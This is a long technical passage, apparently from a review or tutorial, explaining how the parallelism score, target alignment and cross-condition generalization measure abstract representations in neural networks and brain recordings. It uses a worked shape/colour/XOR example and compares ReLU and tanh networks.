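A squared length can't be negative, so the PS can't fall below −1/(m − 1). The minimum is −1 for two coding directions, −1/3 for four and −1/7 for eight. A score of −0.3 is therefore near the minimum in an experiment with eight conditions, which has four coding directions. With four conditions there are only two coding directions, and the same score means the angle between them is 107 degrees. The equation also makes the PS faster to compute, because summing the unit vectors replaces the loop over pairs.

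With more than two coding directions, different arrangements can have the same average cosine. Four mutually perpendicular directions score 0. Three identical directions and a fourth that points the opposite way also score 0, because three of the six cosines are 1 and three are −1. The individual cosines distinguish the first arrangement, where shape has no consistent direction, from the second, where it has the same direction in all but one case.

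### Two definitions

The steps above follow Alleman and colleagues, who pair conditions by their known latent variables, such as a red square with a red circle because both are red. Bernardi and colleagues instead try every one-to-one matching between the conditions on the two sides of a dichotomy, compute the average cosine for each matching, and keep the highest. We call these two versions the known-pairing PS and the maximum PS.

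The four conditions allow two ways to pair squares with circles. The known pairing for shape keeps colour fixed. The crossed pairing matches the red square with the blue circle and the blue square with the red circle. In the running example, its coding directions are 2(a·e1 + b·e2) and 2(a·e1 − b·e2), and their cosine is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). The cosine now depends on the colour strength but not on the XOR strength, because both conditions in each pair have the same XOR value. For example, s·c is +1 for both the red square and the blue circle.

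| Hidden layer (a,b,d) | Known pairing | Crossed pairing | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,3) | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,3,3) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The definitions agree on the three standard layers but disagree on (1,0,3). In that layer, the condition means are the corners of a rectangle, with shape along the short side and the XOR along the long side. The step from circle to square is (2, 0, 6) in red and (2, 0, −6) in blue, and the cosine between these steps is −0.8. The crossed steps are both (2, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1.

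The right score depends on the claim. For the claim that shape has the same direction in red and in blue, the right score is −0.8. A classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles would get both blue shapes wrong. The maximum PS supports a weaker claim, that some way of matching squares with circles makes the steps parallel. Calling that independence from colour would be misleading.

The maximum makes sense when no pairing has priority. In the monkey experiment, Bernardi and colleagues could have paired conditions across the two contexts by image or by reward, and they didn't want to assume which would give the more parallel steps. They also wanted to treat all 35 dichotomies alike, and most of these have no name and no natural partner variable. The pairing is also ambiguous in their digit network, where fixing both parity and size still leaves two digits in each group, so 1 could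 pair with 2 or with 4. It is useful to report which pairing gives the maximum, because it can reveal which variable was held fixed.

Searching through all the pairings also quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. P conditions allow (P/2)! pairings, which is 24 for eight conditions, 40,320 for sixteen and about 21 trillion for thirty-two. Using the known pairing takes only one calculation.

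Ito and colleagues used known pairs in a much larger design, with variables that take four values instead of two. In a scanner, 96 people followed 64 different instructions, each combining one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. To compare two logic rules, the researchers found the 16 pairs of instructions that differed only in which of the two logic rules they used. Each pair gave one coding direction, and the cosines among the 16 directions gave the score for that contrast. They then averaged the scores over all the contrasts between logic rules, and did the same for the sensory and motor rules.

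### Why the maximum is biased upward

The maximum PS can't be lower than the known-pairing PS, and random variation alone makes it higher on average. A layer with a single unit is the simplest illustration. Suppose its average activities for the four conditions are random numbers. Each coding direction is then just a sign, and each cosine is +1 or −1. The four numbers can fall on a line in three equally likely ways:

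- Both squares lie on the same side of both circles. Either pairing gives 1.
- One shape lies on the outside and the other on the inside. Either pairing gives −1.
- The shapes alternate along the line. One pairing gives 1 and the other −1.

The known-pairing PS averages 0 over these cases, as expected for random numbers. The maximum PS averages 1/3 because in the alternating case it is always the higher of the two values.

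The bias shrinks as the random means spread over more dimensions, so it matters most for layers whose activity occupies only a few. For N units with independent random means, it is roughly 0.4/√N, or 0.04 for 100 units. A maximum PS from one study isn't directly comparable with a known-pairing PS from another, and a chance level for the maximum PS has to come from the same search over pairings.

### What counts as a high score

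When conditions are equidistant, the PS is 0 for any pairing and any number of conditions, because steps between separate pairs of equidistant points are always perpendicular. Target alignment has no fixed baseline of zero, and for the tetrahedron its baseline was 0.577. A PS above zero is therefore easier to interpret, but the reader still needs to know how far above zero a score could be by chance.

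Bernardi and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they randomly reassigned condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, keeping the number of trials per condition the same. They then recomputed the PS, repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times. The shuffle removes nearly all structure except each neuron's range of activity, so a score well outside the shuffled values shows that the recordings contain some consistent information about the conditions.

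The other control, a random geometry, moves the condition means to random positions drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. It then rescales them to keep their total variance. The conditions remain as distinct as before, but their arrangement has no structure. This control is better suited to testing the claim that a layer is organised by shape, rather than merely encoding it. For each measure, Bernardi and colleagues showed whichever control gave the wider spread, which for the PS was the shuffle.

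Both controls can underestimate the spread of chance scores when the activity has few effective dimensions. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√ν, where ν is the effective dimension of the random activity. Shuffling each unit separately breaks the correlations between units, so a layer of 100 units with equal variance gets a standard deviation of 0.1. Shuffling each representation as a whole keeps those correlations, and gives 0.5 if the representations have an effective dimension of 4. A PS of 0.6 is therefore 6 standard deviations above zero when units are shuffled separately, but only 1.2 when whole representations are shuffled. The random-geometry control has the same problem if it scatters the means equally over all units. Drawing the means with the layer's own covariance fixes this. Shuffling whole representations is always possible in an artificial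 network, where every unit responds to the same input, but it wasn't possible for most of the monkey data because the researchers recorded relatively few neurons at the same time.

A small PS can still be statistically significant. Ito and colleagues tested significance by shuffling labels within each group of rules 1,000 times and correcting for the number of brain regions. Significant regions had an average PS of only 0.29 for motor rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.15 for sensory rules, so their coding directions were on average nearer to perpendicular than to parallel.

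The PS of the labels is another reference point. A network that reports shape, or shape and colour, has labels with a PS of 1 for shape. If it has to report shape, colour and their XOR, its labels form a tetrahedron with a PS of 0, and a hidden layer that mirrored them perfectly would also score 0. Alleman and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks, where the PS fell when the labels had many dimensions.

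### Comparing all dichotomies

One can also rank a variable's PS against those of all other balanced splits of the conditions. Bernardi and colleagues computed the maximum PS for all 35 balanced dichotomies of their eight conditions, using activity from around the end of one trial and the start of the next. In the two prefrontal areas, the variables that defined the task (context, reward and action) had the three highest scores. In the hippocampus, context and reward had the two highest scores, but action scored no better than chance, although a decoder could identify it from the activity.

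Bernardi and colleagues warn against treating the other 34 scores as a sample of what chance would produce, because the scores aren't independent. Each dichotomy agrees with 16 of the others on six of the eight conditions, so strong structure in one variable carries over to many of the other dichotomies. With four conditions, the dependence is exact. If colour is held fixed, the PS of the XOR is always minus the PS of shape, because the XOR reverses shape's coding direction in blue and leaves it unchanged in red.

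All 35 scores also come from the same arrangement of points, so ranking first shows only that the variable stands out from the other variables in this layer. Estimating the probability that an unstructured layer would reach the same score requires a shuffle or a random geometry. Because the rank depends on the other variables, even a clearly parallel variable can rank third or fourth in a layer where several are parallel.

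The number of comparisons also matters. If 35 dichotomies are tested at the 5 per cent level, one or two should pass by chance. Bernardi and colleagues had named context, reward and action as their variables of interest beforehand, so those three results are more convincing than three picked out afterwards.

### Data without a grid of conditions

The PS needs at least two conditions on each side of a variable, and many data sets don't have them. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, sorts its pictures into ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks, and records no other variables. A network trained to name these classes has one condition per label, so there is only one step from "cat" to "truck" and no second step to compare it with.

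Alleman and colleagues avoided this problem by merging the ten classes into five labels, two classes to each, and training networks on the merged labels. The original classes then serve as the conditions. Since the network never has to separate the two classes within a label, they could test whether the difference between two labels has the same direction for both classes. They did the same with STL-10, a similar collection, using a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18.

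Merging classes creates conditions but no second variable to determine how to pair them across labels. Suppose that cats and dogs share one label, and cars and trucks another. The steps could run from cat to car and from dog to truck, or from cat to truck and from dog to car. One has to average over both pairings or take the maximum, which is biased upward. The score can also depend on which classes are merged. Cats and dogs already look alike, so parallel steps are easier to achieve for that label than for one that joins cats with trucks. Repeating the analysis with several random groupings reduces this dependence.

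Data with several recorded variables raise a different problem because those variables may be correlated with an unrecorded one. Suppose a layer represents the four conditions as a tetrahedron, with a PS of 0, but the squares in the data are larger than the circles in both colours. If the layer also represents size, in its own direction and with a strength of 2, both coding directions for shape gain the same extra component. The PS rises to (1 + 4 − 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 0.67. This increase comes from size, and balancing size across the conditions would remove it.

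Some combinations may be missing from the data. If there are no blue squares, there is no coding direction for shape among blue items, and with only two colours the PS can't be computed. With more variables, one can drop the incomplete setting and average over the rest, which changes m and therefore the lowest possible score.

### Noisy condition means

Condition means from a few inputs contain sampling noise, and this noise pulls the PS towards zero. It is independent in each condition, so it doesn't change the inner product of two coding directions on average, but it makes both of them longer. If each true coding direction has length L, and each of N units has noise variance σ² and n inputs per condition, the score shrinks by a factor of about

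L² / (L² + 2Nσ²/n).

The two-point layer from the previous section, with 100 units and a noise variance of 0.1 per unit, has L = 2 and a true PS of 1. The expected score is about 0.50 with five pictures per condition, 0.67 with ten and 0.91 with fifty. Target alignment computed from the same fifty pictures per condition is above 0.99. Target alignment squares the variance in each direction, so noise spread thinly over many directions barely affects it. The length of a coding direction includes the noise from all directions, so the PS needs more pictures in wider layers. With 1,000 units and the same noise per unit, fifty pictures per condition give a PS of only 0.5.

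This makes low scores in brain data hard to interpret. Bernardi and colleagues required at least ten trials per condition for each neuron. Ito and colleagues presented each of their 64 instructions in only two short blocks, so noise is probably part of why their scores fall below 1. They also deliberately added noise to the inputs of their artificial networks before measuring the PS, and they attribute the low scores there to that noise.

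Real irregularities in the arrangement lower the PS, as sampling noise does. In a simulation, Bernardi and colleagues placed a cube in a 100-dimensional space and displaced each corner in its own random direction. When the displacement is half the length of a side, the PS falls to about 0.67, the same value the perfectly parallel two-point layer gets from ten pictures. Using more pictures would distinguish the two cases, because the score would rise only if the irregularity came from sampling.

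When more data aren't available, one can correct the lengths for noise by splitting the inputs of each condition into two halves, computing the coding direction from each half, and using the inner product of the two directions in place of the squared length. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the inner product. The corrected score can exceed 1, and it is unstable when the variable has little effect on the layer.

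### Standardising each unit

Bernardi and colleagues divided each recorded neuron's activity by its standard deviation across trials, which prevents a few very active neurons from determining the result. They did not standardise the units of their simulated digit network. As with target alignment, rescaling units separately can change the PS a lot, but rotating or rescaling the whole layer does not.

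The slightly warped square (1, 1, 0.2) has a PS of 0.92 for shape. If one unit carries shape, another colour and a third the weak XOR, dividing each unit by its standard deviation over the four condition means gives all three the same strength. The square becomes a tetrahedron and the PS drops to 0. If the layer instead spreads the same arrangement over four units, each with an equal share of all three parts, the units already have equal variance, so the same division leaves the PS at 0.92.

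Noise reduces the effect of standardising when the standard deviation is computed from single inputs. With a noise variance of 1 in each of the three units, the total variances are 2, 2 and 1.04, and standardising lowers the PS only to 0.86, ignoring sampling error in the means. Artificial networks usually have far less noise than neurons, so standardising is riskier there. It can give a unit that barely responds to anything as much influence as the unit that carries the label. Raw activities are therefore safer for comparing networks.

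## Reading the two scores together and against linear classifiers

Target alignment and the parallelism score can rank two layers in opposite orders. The table gives both scores for five versions of the running example, where the network's only label is shape.

| Hidden layer (a,b,d) | Target alignment | PS of shape |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.707 | 1 |
| (1,3,0) | 0.11 | 1 |
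| (1,0.5,0.5) | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.577 | 0 |

The square (1,1,0) has a higher PS than (1,0.5,0.5) but a lower target alignment. The colour part b and the XOR part d have equal effects on target alignment, which is a²/√(a⁴ + b⁴ + d⁴) and falls as either part grows. Only the XOR part lowers the PS, which is (a² − d²)/(a² + d²). Swapping b and d therefore changes only the PS. For example, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) both have a target alignment of 0.707, but the first has a PS of 1 and the second a PS of 0.

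### What each combination means

When both scores are 1, the layer has the same arrangement as the labels, and nothing about colour is left.

A PS of 1 with a target alignment of 0.707 means that the layer also represents something the label doesn't require. In the square, it represents colour along a separate direction.

In (1,3,0), colour accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. A reader who looked only at the target alignment might conclude that the layer barely represents shape, although shape still has one consistent direction.

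The layer (1,0.5,0.5) has the reverse problem. Shape accounts for two thirds of the variance, so the arrangement is close to that of the labels. But the rest of the variance includes some XOR, which tilts the shape direction in opposite ways for red and blue inputs, so the two directions are 53 degrees apart.

The tetrahedron's scores, 0.577 and 0, are what one expects from four unrelated points.

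A high target alignment does guarantee a minimum PS. Suppose a layer has target alignment t for a single label. The PS is lowest when the XOR part is responsible for the whole shortfall from 1, which gives

PS ≥ (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q = √(1/t² − 1).

This holds for any four condition means as long as t is above 0.707, even if the shape, colour and XOR parts are not perpendicular. The minimum PS is 0.35 for t = 0.9 and 0.75 for t = 0.99, so PS can be below 1 even when target alignment is nearly perfect. A high PS does not guarantee a high target alignment, since a PS of 1 is compatible with any target alignment above 0.

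### Decoding within and across conditions

Both scores describe how points are arranged. Researchers often care about that arrangement because of what a linear classifier could do with it, which they can test directly in two ways.

Ordinary linear decoding works as follows:

1. Set aside some inputs from every condition.
2. Train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, to separate the two sides of a dichotomy using the remaining inputs.
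3. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average.

Bernardi and colleagues set aside five trials per condition, trained on at least ten, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) differs from ordinary decoding only in how the data are split into training and test sets. To compute it for shape, one trains a classifier to decode shape from red items and tests it on blue ones, then does the reverse and averages the two accuracies. According to Fascianelli and colleagues, ordinary decoding requires generalisation only across trials, while CCGP also requires it across conditions.

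With more than two variables, the training conditions can be chosen in different ways. Alleman and colleagues fix all the other variables at one setting, train there, and test at every other setting. Bernardi and colleagues train on three of the four conditions on each side of a dichotomy and test on the remaining condition from each side, which gives 16 possible splits. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses the same 16-split procedure.

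The choice of training pairs matters most when there are few conditions. With four conditions, training on any square and any circle includes crossed pairs, such as the red square and the blue circle. In the layer (1,3,0), a classifier trained on that pair learns mostly colour and misclassifies both remaining conditions. Average accuracy over all four training pairs is therefore 50 per cent, even though a classifier trained on the red shapes classifies the blue ones perfectly.

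This problem doesn't arise when eight conditions lie at the corners of a box and the classifier trains on three corners from each of two opposite faces. Viewed face-on, the two triangles formed by these corners always overlap or touch, so the shortest line between them runs straight across the box. A maximum-margin classifier therefore finds the right direction in all 16 splits, however long the box's other edges are.

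In the running example, CCGP is the accuracy of a classifier trained on one colour and tested on the other. The results in the next table assume Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and plenty of training inputs. The decoding columns give the accuracy of readouts along e1, e2 and e3.

| Hidden layer (a,b,d) | Decoding shape | Decoding colour | Decoding XOR | CCGP of shape |
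|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 98% | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| (1,1,0) | 98% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| (1,3,0) | 98% | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| (1,0.5,0.5) | 98% | 84% | 84% | 91% |
| (1,1,1) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% |

Decoding shape gives the same accuracy in all five layers, so it can't distinguish between them. Decoding the untrained dichotomies is more informative because it shows what other information the layer contains. CCGP varies with the PS, not with target alignment. It is the same for the first three layers, even though their target alignments range from 1 to 0.11.

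The monkey recordings show this difference. After an image appeared, Bernardi and colleagues could decode context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, another prefrontal area, decoding accuracy just before the image was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. High CCGP always came with high decoding accuracy, as one would expect, because a classifier trained on every condition has the easier task.

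CCGP averages 50 per cent, the chance level, when the condition means are arranged at random, but any single random arrangement can give a value well above or below that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore took their error bars for CCGP from the random-geometry control. Because CCGP also depends on noise, they shuffled the neuron labels separately for each condition's cloud of trials, which keeps the size and shape of the noise but changes its direction.

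### The digit experiment

The digit network of Bernardi and colleagues is a useful test of the measures because they knew which variables should stand out. They trained it on about 48,000 images of the digits 1 to 8. It had two hidden layers of 100 units with a tanh-like activation function, and four output units, for odd, even, small and large. The digits' shapes have nothing to do with either label, so any grouping by parity or size in the hidden layers had to come from training.

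In the last hidden layer, parity and size had the highest CCGP and the highest PS, and no other dichotomy's CCGP differed significantly from that of a random geometry. Decoding accuracy averaged 0.96 over all 35 dichotomies, so a readout trained on the same layer could have decoded almost any of the other 33.

Bernardi and colleagues conclude from this that a network can output a variable without representing it in a form that generalises. The experiment shows that the PS and CCGP can recover the trained variables when the inputs have no competing structure. It is weaker evidence about networks with structured inputs, where an untrained variable could have a high PS because it already had one in the inputs.

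A moderately warped square has both high decoding accuracy for every variable and high CCGP for a few. In the layer (1,1,0.5), with noise of 0.2 in every direction, a readout along e3 decodes the XOR with 99.4 per cent accuracy, and the CCGP of shape is above 99.9 per cent, although the PS is only 0.6.

Bernardi and colleagues found the same combination in the monkeys. They compared the recordings with an artificial box-shaped arrangement whose side lengths were chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP of context, reward and action. If the brain's arrangement were such a box, the average decoding accuracy over all 35 dichotomies should also have matched. In all three brain areas, the average accuracy was higher than in any of 100 simulated boxes, so the real arrangement was warped in a way that made more dichotomies decodable.

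### Why decoding is so easy to pass

A flat boundary can split eight points that span seven dimensions into any two groups. A layer of 100 units has far more than seven dimensions, so high decoding accuracy is unsurprising if noise is low.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that the same is true of continuous variables, even in an untrained network. They took random positions in a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small ReLU network. With random weights and about 100 hidden units, a linear probe (a linear readout fitted afterward) recovered the position almost perfectly.

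They then did the reverse and measured how much of the layer's variance was a linear function of position. The share was about 20 per cent in wide untrained networks. In networks of 1,024 units trained to report the position, it was 78 per cent, or 99 per cent when training also penalised large weights. The probe's fit was perfect in both trained versions.

This reverse measure resembles target alignment, because it depends on how much variance the variable accounts for. For shape in the running example, it equals a²/(a² + b² + d²), which is 0.1 for (1,3,0). Like target alignment, it can't distinguish the effect of colour from that of XOR, since both lower it equally. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also test whether a probe still works on inputs outside its training distribution, which is similar to CCGP. The trained networks did better on this test at small and moderate widths, but the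 untrained ones did almost as well when they were very wide. So good transfer is stronger evidence than good decoding, but it doesn't prove that a network has learned the variable.

### Predicting transfer from the PS

Yang and colleagues give a formula that connects the PS to the error of a transferred classifier. Suppose a probe learns shape from red items and then classifies blue ones. Its error is approximately

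error ≈ Φ(−PS·|u| / (2σ)),

where u is the coding direction in the test conditions (from the blue circle to the blue square), σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The probe is the red coding direction divided by its length.
2. Subtract the midpoint of the two blue means from every blue item. The blue square's mean is now at u/2 and the blue circle's at −u/2.
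3. Project both onto the probe. The cosine between the probe and u is the PS, so the projections are +PS·|u|/2 and −PS·|u|/2.
4. Classify by sign. An error occurs when noise carries an item past zero, which has the probability given by the formula if the noise is Gaussian.

The PS thus acts as a multiplier on the distance between the two test conditions. The table gives the error for two values of that distance.

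| PS | Error when the distance is 4σ | Error when the distance is 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 99.4% |

A negative PS makes the probe worse than guessing because the shape direction for blue objects partly opposes the one for red objects. Yang and colleagues tested the formula in a deep ReLU network trained on synthetic data, and its predictions closely matched the measured transfer error as training progressed.

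Step 2 re-centres the test conditions, which gives the probe a new threshold for blue items. If half the blue items are squares, re-centring needs no shape labels, because the midpoint is the average of all blue items. The usual CCGP procedure doesn't re-centre, so the classifier keeps the threshold it learned on red items. This makes no difference in the running example, because the colour direction is perpendicular to the probe and both midpoints project to zero.

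### A PS of 1 with CCGP at chance

The difference matters as soon as colour and shape share a direction. Take the condition means

z = s·e1 + c·(3·e1 + e2).

The red square is at (4, 1), the red circle at (2, 1), the blue square at (−2, −1) and the blue circle at (−4, −1). Going from circle to square adds (2, 0) in both colours, so the PS of shape is 1. A classifier trained on red labels an item a square when its first coordinate is above 3. Both blue items are below 3, so it labels both as circles. A classifier trained on blue has its threshold at −3 and labels both red items as squares. CCGP is therefore 50 per cent, but re-centring each colour on its own mean would make transfer perfect.

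The PS of colour is also 1, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem. The four points form a parallelogram, and Bernardi and colleagues list this geometry among the cases where parallel coding directions don't ensure generalisation. The problem shows up in the angle between the shape and colour directions, whose cosine is 0.95 here but would be 0 in a rectangle.

A much smaller overlap is enough. If g replaces the 3 in the formula, the red threshold is at g and the blue square is at 1 − g, so the blue square is on the wrong side when g is above 0.5. Even a layer with a single unit can show this. If its average activity is s + 0.6c, the squares are at 1.6 and 0.4 and the circles are at −0.4 and −1.6, so a threshold at zero separates the squares from the circles. The PS is 1 and target alignment is 0.735, well above the baseline of 0.577. Yet a classifier trained on red puts its threshold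 at 0.6 and misclassifies the blue square as a circle, and without noise, CCGP is 50 per cent.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim. The PS is the right test of whether shape has the same direction in both colours, which doesn't depend on where the threshold falls. Claiming that a readout trained on some conditions would work unchanged on new ones requires testing with CCGP, because an ordinary readout has one fixed threshold.

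### Unequal separation and skewed noise

Bernardi and colleagues describe two other ways in which a high PS can go with poor transfer. In one, the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions. The trapezoid from the previous section has parallel shape directions, but its squares and circles are 3 apart in red and only 1 apart in blue. With noise of 0.5, a classifier trained on red misclassifies 16 per cent of blue items, while one trained on blue misclassifies about 0.1 per cent of red items. Yang and colleagues' formula covers this case, since |u| is the distance in the test conditions. It is debatable whether the errors on blue reflect poor transfer, because a classifier trained on the blue items would also misclassify 16 per cent of them.

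Skewed noise is a more serious problem because it tilts a trained classifier away from the line between the means. The formula doesn't account for this tilt, which may transfer poorly to other conditions.

The square (1,1,0) has a PS of 1 for both shape and colour, and the two directions are perpendicular. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 along both e1 and e2, with a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier of shape on red items uses the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. This cuts the error on red items from 2.3 per cent to 0.04 per cent. But the second coordinate also encodes colour, so changing from red to blue shifts every item towards "square". Nearly all blue circles are therefore classified as squares, and the error on blue items is 49 per cent.

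A classifier based only on the difference of means would have had the same 2.3 per cent error in both colours. A low CCGP can therefore come from the choice of classifier as well as from the arrangement of the means. Running both kinds of classifier separates the two causes. Bernardi and colleagues note that high parallelism does lead to high CCGP if the coding directions of different variables are roughly perpendicular and the noise is equal in all directions.

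### Different PS, same CCGP

CCGP can also miss differences that the PS detects. When Alleman and colleagues varied the number of labels, CCGP mostly behaved like the PS, but in several cases the PS differed greatly while CCGP differed little, particularly when the network had few outputs. They suggest that the classifier's task may be easier in those cases.

The transfer formula is consistent with that explanation. When the test conditions are 10σ apart, lowering the PS from 1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Without noise, the running example has a CCGP of 100 per cent for every PS above zero, because the tilted probe still puts each item on the correct side. CCGP is most sensitive to the PS when conditions overlap. In artificial networks they often overlap very little, so CCGP can stay at its maximum while the geometry changes considerably.

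Training on several conditions at once has a similar effect. Suppose a variable has four coding directions of equal length, with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. A probe trained at one setting then has a cosine of 0.5 with the coding direction at any other. A probe that averages three of the directions has a cosine of 0.61 with the fourth, because the parts that differ between settings partly cancel. At a distance of 4σ, the error falls from 16 to 11 per cent with no change in the PS. CCGP values from studies that train on different numbers of conditions are therefore not directly comparable.

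All of these tests attach a new classifier to a trained network. One can also compare the PS with the network's own accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. For a task about the shapes of objects, *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.73 between the two, which leaves almost half of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

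## How the activation function, the inputs and noise change the scores

Changing the activation function can greatly alter both scores, even when the network performs its task equally well. Alleman and colleagues showed this in experiments that varied the activation function, the arrangement of the inputs and the amount of noise.

### The four-cluster task

In the basic task, every input belongs to one of four clusters. The cluster centres are random patterns whose coordinates come from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each input is a centre plus noise, also of variance 1, in every coordinate. Two clusters have one label and two have the other. In the running example, the clusters are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and the network has to output the shape. Because the centres are unrelated, "red" and "blue" only name the two clusters within each label.

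The networks had a single hidden layer of tanh or ReLU units. Training adjusted only the weights into this layer, while each unit's readout weight stayed at +1 or −1. Freezing the readout made the learning easier to analyse, but it could also have caused the results. Alleman and colleagues therefore repeated the training with random frozen readout weights, and again with trainable ones, and the scores developed in essentially the same way.

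The results are averages over 20 simulated networks, each trained for 40,000 steps. The tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task. The tanh layers developed high target alignment, PS and CCGP, while the ReLU layers kept more of the arrangement of the inputs and had higher input alignment.

Decoding accuracy for the label rose during training in both the ReLU and tanh networks. Accuracy for the untrained dichotomies rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks, but the plotted values all lie between about 0.9 and 1. The tanh layers therefore still represented the difference between red and blue squares, but weakly. Such a weak difference hardly affects target alignment but can be enough for a decoder to tell the colors apart.

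### How a hidden unit learns

Take a hidden unit with input weights w and a fixed readout weight. Apart from the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes w by

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the inputs xᵢ and f′ is the slope of the activation function. The error term εᵢ is the readout weight times the difference between the correct label and the network's output. For a unit with readout weight +1, εᵢ is positive for squares and negative for circles, so squares pull the weights towards themselves and circles push them away. The slope sets the strength of each pull, and an input on a flat part of the activation function has no effect.

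Alleman and colleagues tracked how the weights moved along two kinds of axis. The inter-class axis is the sum of the two square centres minus the sum of the two circle centres. Moving along it makes a unit respond more to all squares and less to all circles. An intra-class axis is the difference between two centres with the same label, such as red square minus blue square. Moving along it makes the unit prefer one colour of square. In a linear network, the activation function has the same slope everywhere, so the weights would move only along the inter-class axis.

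The expected path of each unit was drawn assuming that the error has the same size for all four clusters. All tanh units moved towards the inter-class axis. Some ReLU units did too, but others developed a growing preference for one cluster within a class.

To see why, suppose the four centres are perpendicular and have length one, and there is no noise. The unit's preactivation for a cluster, w·xᵢ, then changes by εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) at each step, independently of the other clusters. Let the readout weight be +1, the size of the error be 0.1, and the unit's initial preactivation be 0.5 for both red clusters and −0.5 for both blue ones.

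- **ReLU.** The slope is 1 for the red clusters and 0 for the blue ones. After 100 steps, the preactivation for red squares has grown to 10.5. The one for red circles has fallen to zero and stopped there. The blue clusters have not moved, so the unit now responds only to red squares.
- **Tanh.** The slope is positive everywhere, so both squares rise and both circles fall. Red squares start ahead, but they reach the flat part of the curve sooner and slow down while blue squares catch up. After 100 steps, the activity is about 0.97 for both squares and −0.97 for both circles.

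The ReLU unit has strengthened the preference it started with, whereas the tanh unit has lost it.

The same rule gives the scores of a whole ReLU layer. Each preactivation is equally likely to start positive or negative. Of the units with readout weight +1, a quarter therefore start active for both squares, a quarter for only the red square, a quarter for only the blue square and a quarter for neither. These units keep their responses to squares and lose any response to circles, so the last quarter becomes inactive for all inputs. Units with readout weight −1 follow the same pattern with squares and circles swapped.

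If all the surviving responses grow by the same large amount, the inner product is proportional to 2 for a cluster with itself, 1 for two clusters of the same shape and 0 for two clusters of different shapes. In the running example's notation, a² : b² : d² = 3 : 1 : 1.

| Hidden layer | Target alignment | PS of shape | Input alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, before training | 0.577 | 0 | 1 |
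| ReLU, after training | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.870 |
| Tanh, after training | 1 | 1 | 0.577 |

Both layers start as the tetrahedron, because a wide layer with random weights keeps unrelated inputs equally far apart. Training moves both towards the labels, but the ReLU layer stops partway. These values are idealised, since real inputs are noisy and training ends before every unit reaches its final state.

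### Which part of the curve is responsible

Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that could explain the result. It levels off at both ends, and it is nearly straight around zero, where ReLU has a kink. Alleman and colleagues used modified versions of ReLU to separate the effects of these differences, on tasks with 32 inputs and one or five labels.

The clipped ReLU, min(max(x, 0), 1), keeps the kink at zero but levels off at 1. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. A shifted ReLU, max(x + b, 0), still grows without limit, but a positive b moves the kink away from zero. (The paper prints the condition as b < 0, apparently a sign error.) The shift raised target alignment only modestly. With it, units whose preactivations start near zero at first respond to all inputs in the same way and move along the inter-class axis, until some inputs fall below the kink and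 stop contributing.

The clipped ReLU result supports the levelling-off explanation, but the noise-free calculation would not have predicted it. In that calculation, a blue square with a preactivation of −0.5 lies on a flat part of the clipped ReLU too, so a unit that at first responded only to red squares would keep doing so. Noise probably makes the difference, because at the start of training, noise of variance 1 changes a unit's preactivation about as much as switching to another cluster does. If the average preactivation for blue squares is one standard deviation below zero, 16 per cent of blue squares still activate the unit and contribute to its weight updates. With clipping, the contribution from red squares shrinks as their preactivations pass 1, and the unit's response to blue squares can catch up. Training clipped networks without noise would test this.

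### From XOR to unrelated inputs

The arrangement of the inputs limits what any activation function can achieve in one layer. Alleman and colleagues varied it with a number δ, which sets how easily a flat boundary can separate the two labels. In the notation of the running example, one can write such inputs as

x = δ·s·e1 + c·e2 + s·c·e3.

At δ = 1 the four centres are equally far apart, as in the basic task. At δ = 0 they lie at the corners of a square, with the centres for the red and blue squares on one diagonal and those for the circles on the other. Reporting the shape is then an XOR problem, which no flat boundary can solve. Input-output alignment is δ²/√(δ⁴ + 2), which is 0 at δ = 0, 0.17 at δ = 0.5 and 0.577 at δ = 1.

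At δ = 0, both tanh and ReLU networks ended up with a low target alignment, PS and CCGP. Alleman and colleagues call this unsurprising, because one layer can't produce the arrangement of the labels from these inputs. A short argument gives the exact limits for any activation function that never decreases:

1. The two diagonals of the square cross at their midpoints. For every hidden unit, the preactivations of the two squares therefore have the same sum as those of the two circles.
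2. One pair must then lie outside the other. Suppose the order from highest to lowest is red square, red circle, blue circle, blue square. The activation function keeps this order.
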